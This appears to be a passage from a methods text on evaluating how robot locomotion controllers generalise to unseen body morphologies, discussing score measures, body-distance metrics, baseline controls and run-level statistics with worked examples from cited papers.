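The floor could be the score of a controller that stands still. Suppose standing still scores 1,000 points, a specialist scores 3,000 and the tested controller scores 2,000. Dividing 2,000 by 3,000 gives 67 per cent, but the controller has made only half of the specialist's improvement over standing still. The score can exceed 100 per cent if the specialist has learned badly, as it had on the humanoid NUGUS.

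### Measures and their blind spots

In the table, r is a training run, m is a test body, and c_r is the controller from run r. H is the controllers' mean score on the held-out bodies, and T is their mean score on the training bodies.

| Measure | Formula | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean held-out score | H = average of J(c_r, m) over every r and m | failure on a few bodies |
| Generalisation gap | T − H | poor performance on all bodies |
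| Share retained | H / T | poor performance on all bodies |
| Worst body | lowest value, over m, of the average of J(c_r, m) over r | whether any controller could do better |
| Worst run | lowest value, over r, of the average of J(c_r, m) over m | tends to fall as runs are added |
| Fraction above a threshold τ | number of bodies with an average of at least τ, divided by the number of test bodies | how far the others fell short |
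| Score against size of change | H(δ) = average over r and over bodies changed by δ | differences between bodies with the same δ |

One measure is not enough, as published scores show. *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025) reports the rewards that six unseen bodies earned on an obstacle-avoidance task, before and after the whole network was trained further on each body.

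| Body | Zero-shot | After further training | Zero-shot as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 2,254 | 56% |
| 2 | 592 | 1,984 | 30% |
| 3 | 137 | 2,001 | 7% |
| 4 | 2,453 | 3,560 | 69% |
| 5 | 686 | 2,047 | 33% |
| 6 | 2,477 | 3,595 | 69% |

The mean zero-shot score is 1,267, but the worst body scores 137. Further training raised that body's score to about the level of bodies 2 and 5, so it is not unusually hard to control. Five of the six bodies score above 500 and three score above 1,000, so the fraction that passes depends heavily on the threshold.

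Bodies 4 and 6 also scored within about 1 per cent of each other before and after training. If they are nearly the same body, the test counts one success twice. Without body 6, the mean drops to 1,025.

Researchers can publish the result for each body even when they test more bodies. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) plots scores for 70 unseen robots on each of four terrains, averaged over ten runs. It also compares how often two methods scored below 500. Readers can then see whether a higher mean comes from small gains on most robots or large gains on a few.

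Changes in the reward affect the gap and the share retained differently. Suppose a controller scores 2,000 on its training bodies and 1,000 on held-out ones. Doubling every score doubles the gap but leaves the share at 50 per cent. Adding a bonus of 1,000 points to every score leaves the gap at 1,000 but raises the share to 67 per cent. If only the training score includes the bonus, the share falls to 33 per cent. The share also loses its meaning when scores are negative or close to zero.

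Both measures need a fresh training score, obtained by running the finished controllers again on the training bodies. An optimiser that keeps the controller with the best recorded score tends to pick one that was lucky in that trial. Its score would probably fall in a second trial on the same body, and this drop would look like poor generalisation.

When only one factor varies, the most informative measure is a curve of score against size of change, because it can show where a controller starts to fail. The plot should also show a specialist's score at each size for reference. Plotting each run as a separate line also helps, because if half the runs collapse at a certain length and the rest are unaffected, their average looks like a gentle decline.

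### Share retained on the shortened Ants

The choice of measure can change the winner, as the results in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* illustrate. The plain static network scored 3,513 on the standard Ant and 2,095 on the Ants with slightly shortened legs, retaining 60 per cent of its score.

| Controller | Score on shortened Ants | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2,095 | 60% |
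| Static with input noise | 2,256 | 75% |
| Plastic, 1,536 rules | 2,323 | 88% |
| Plastic, 384 rules | 2,267 | 90% |

The controllers with 384 rules kept the largest share of their standard-body score, but those with 1,536 rules had the highest score on the new bodies. The 1,536-rule controllers also did better on the standard Ant, so there is no reason to prefer 384 rules for walking on either kind of body. The noisy static network did almost as well as the 384-rule network on the shortened Ants. It kept only 75 per cent of its standard-body score, compared with 90 per cent for the 384-rule network, mainly because it walked so well on the standard body.

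A weak controller can retain a high share of its score on unseen bodies because it has few points to lose. Controllers that started with 500 rules performed worse than those merged down to 1,536, yet both retained 88 per cent. A controller that scored 200 points on the standard Ant and 190 on the shortened ones would retain 95 per cent and be nearly useless.

These shares are also less exact than they look, because Pedersen and Risi's score for the standard Ant may include rewards for things other than distance. If the 1,536-rule controllers earned just 55 more points from those rewards than the 384-rule controllers did, calculating the shares from distance alone would reverse the order of the two. The gap between the static and plastic networks is too large for a difference of that size to matter.

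*An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* gives an example of controllers that retained similar shares of their training performance but walked different distances on altered bodies. The researchers evolved controllers for a four-legged robot, some of them while its legs grew, then made the legs 5 or 10 per cent longer or shorter. They divided the distance each controller walked with altered legs by the distance it had walked in training. Controllers evolved with and without growth kept similar shares, mostly between 80 and 100 per cent. But those evolved with growth had walked about 50 per cent further in training, so they also walked further with altered legs.

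None of these controllers could have adapted to the change, because their only input was a repeating wave, with no readings from the body. A retained share of 80 per cent or more is therefore possible without any sensing, at least for changes of up to 10 per cent.

### How far a test body is from training

A single measure of distance would make it easier to place whole robots in the three test zones. *McARL* calculates the distance between robots i and j as

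D(i, j) = √( Σ w_k · (z_k(i) − z_k(j))² ), summed over 14 properties.

Here z_k(i) is property k of robot i, minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, and w_k is that property's weight. Mishra and colleagues use a similar formula with 11 masses and joint limits, all weighted equally.

Weighting all properties equally can mislead, and so can counting the properties that lie outside the training range, because some matter more than others. A joint limit, for example, makes no difference if the gait never reaches it. In the MorFiC tests, nine of the 11 properties were outside the range for the AlienGo robot and six for ANYmal-C, yet the policy reached 1.98 m/s on AlienGo and only 0.25 m/s on ANYmal-C. Trunk mass probably mattered more than the count. The heaviest training trunk was 6.9 kg, compared with 11.6 kg for AlienGo and 18.2 kg for ANYmal-C.

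*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* therefore reports how far each of a robot's properties lies from the average of the other seven robots, instead of a single distance. The B2 was 2.29 standard deviations above average in torque for its weight, 1.92 in mass and 1.37 in the length of its stance. Spot deviated by about as much, 2.30, but only in the proportions of its stance. According to the paper, the B2's combination of deviations makes it the harder case. This is plausible, but the tests did not hold out Spot for comparison.

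A more direct approach is to measure how much a reference controller loses on the new body:

L(m) = 1 − J(c_ref, m) / J(c_m, m),

where c_ref is the reference controller and c_m is a specialist trained on body m. Dividing by the specialist's score separates an unfamiliar body from one that is hard for any controller. The next table applies this to trial lengths from the same paper, using the PPO policy that received a description of the body as the reference.

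| Held-out robot | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Reference controller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 40% |
| ANYmal-D | 1.10 | 1.56 | 46% |
| Unitree B2 | 1.20 | 2.29 | 65% |

The three robots have nearly the same average deviation, but the reference controller lost much more on the B2. This loss depends on the controller as well as the body. Another controller might rank the robots differently, and once a controller fails completely, its loss can't distinguish a distant body from a more distant one. The reference controller should also not be one of the methods under comparison, because the test bodies would then be hard for that method by definition.

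Attempts to check whether the physical distance between bodies predicts performance have had mixed results. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) represents each robot as a graph of connected parts and reports a correlation of 0.63 between the similarity of two robots and how well their training updates agreed. Similarity therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in agreement, though agreement during training is not the same as success on a held-out robot.

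*XEWorld* (2026) tests held-out robots directly, using models that predict what a robot's movements will look like. Across five robots, the correlation between prediction error and the distance between the robots' workspaces was 0.55. When one robot was left out, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.71, depending on which one it was. Five robots are too few to validate a measure of distance.

Do and colleagues' results also call for caution, because the codes inferred for the humanoids M3 and N1 were about equally close to the ideal ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match), yet the M3 scored much higher. It is safest to report the physical changes and the reference controller's loss together.

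### Controls

A plastic controller may beat a plain static one on unseen bodies for reasons unrelated to learning the new body. Each control in the table either tests one alternative explanation or provides a reference for comparison.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Static network trained with input noise | Tolerance of small changes explains the result. |
| Static network trained with domain randomisation | More varied training would work just as well. |
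| Recurrent network | Any form of memory would be enough. |
| Equal parameters and training steps | The winner was larger or had more practice. |
| Plastic network with its updates paused | The weights drive the gait without settling on a solution. |
| Specialist trained on the test body | The test body is too difficult for any controller. |

The noise strength and randomisation range need tuning on the validation bodies, like the settings of any other method, because a badly chosen range would make randomisation look weaker than it is. Widening the range can reduce performance. When Mishra and colleagues added much heavier bodies to training, the policy's speed on AlienGo fell from 1.98 to 1.55 m/s and the B1 still barely moved.

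Randomisation must also leave out the factor under test. If leg length is held out, the control can vary friction, mass and motor strength. A second version that varies leg length doesn't test generalisation to an unseen factor, but it is a useful reference for how much an engineer could gain by predicting the change.

A recurrent control should have about as many parameters adjusted by the optimiser as the plastic network, where these can greatly outnumber the weights. The control's memory should be cleared at the start of each trial. If the plastic network has a limit on its weights, the static and recurrent networks should be tested with one too.

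Comparing methods after the same number of training steps is not always fairest, because some methods learn more from each step. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* trained its main rival until it performed as well as the paper's own system on the training robots. The rival needed about twice as many steps to begin converging. Reporting results at both equal steps and equal training performance is better still, provided that test scores are not used to decide when to stop training.

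Mishra and colleagues trained their own six variants with the same reward, PPO settings and number of steps (400 million), so comparing these variants gives good evidence about the design of the network. For most outside methods, they used published weights from other training programmes. Differences between their variants and those methods could therefore also come from the training data, reward or amount of training.

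Pausing the weight updates is most informative when the researcher does it at the same step on a training body and a test body, then swaps the two sets of weights to check whether each works best on the body on which it was learned.

Only the specialist should train on the test body. This does not spoil the test as long as its score is used purely as a reference and does not influence the other controllers. Taking the best of several runs also makes sense only for the specialist, because the aim is to estimate what the body can do. Its final score should then come from fresh trials.

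### Runs, trials and intervals

Only independent training runs can measure how much a method's results vary. If s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_trial the standard deviation between trials of the same controller, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( s_run² / R + s_trial² / (R × K) )

for R runs with K trials each.

Spraggett's ten policies had an average success rate of 72 per cent on Wolfgang, with a standard deviation of 21 points between policies. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that average is 58 to 82 per cent. Treating all 1,000 trials as independent would give an interval of about 69 to 75 per cent, which is far too narrow.

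Chance differences between trials account for only about 5 per cent of the variance between those policies, so running ten times as many trials per policy would reduce the standard error only from 6.6 to 6.5 points. Spreading the original 1,000 trials over 40 policies would reduce it to about 3.5 points, but would take four times as much training.

Published ± figures need a label saying what variation they measure. Mishra and colleagues trained each of their own variants three times, but their standard deviations describe variation between trials, so a reader can't use them to judge whether another training run would give the same result. Packer and colleagues repeated the entire search for good settings five times, which also captures chance variation in the tuning.

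Tests on physical robots often have few trials. Oh and colleagues' policy succeeded in seven of ten trials on an unseen three-legged robot. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. That interval applies only to the policy they tested.

A few unusual runs can dominate a mean. The interquartile mean removes the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 40, 380, 400, 420, 440, 500, 520 and 1,300. The mean is 500, but only three runs scored that high. The interquartile mean, taken over the middle four scores, is 440. This is a better guide to a typical run, but it leaves out the failed run that scored 40, so the worst score should be reported with it.

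A bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

1. Draw eight runs at random from the eight available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Each draw should take a whole run, with its scores on all the test bodies. Drawing scores one by one would treat 30 scores from the same controller as independent. If the claim is about a whole family of bodies from which the test bodies were randomly sampled, the procedure should redraw the bodies as well.

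The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of runs. With five runs, the bootstrap interval for an ordinary mean is typically only about two thirds as wide as the standard t interval, which allows for the small sample. Ten runs are a more reasonable minimum, and detecting small differences takes many more.

Researchers can legitimately select the best run if they choose it by its score on validation bodies, not test bodies, and report the number of runs. An engineer who trains ten controllers and installs one needs only the chosen controller's results on the test bodies, but a researcher comparing two methods needs the results of all ten controllers from each.
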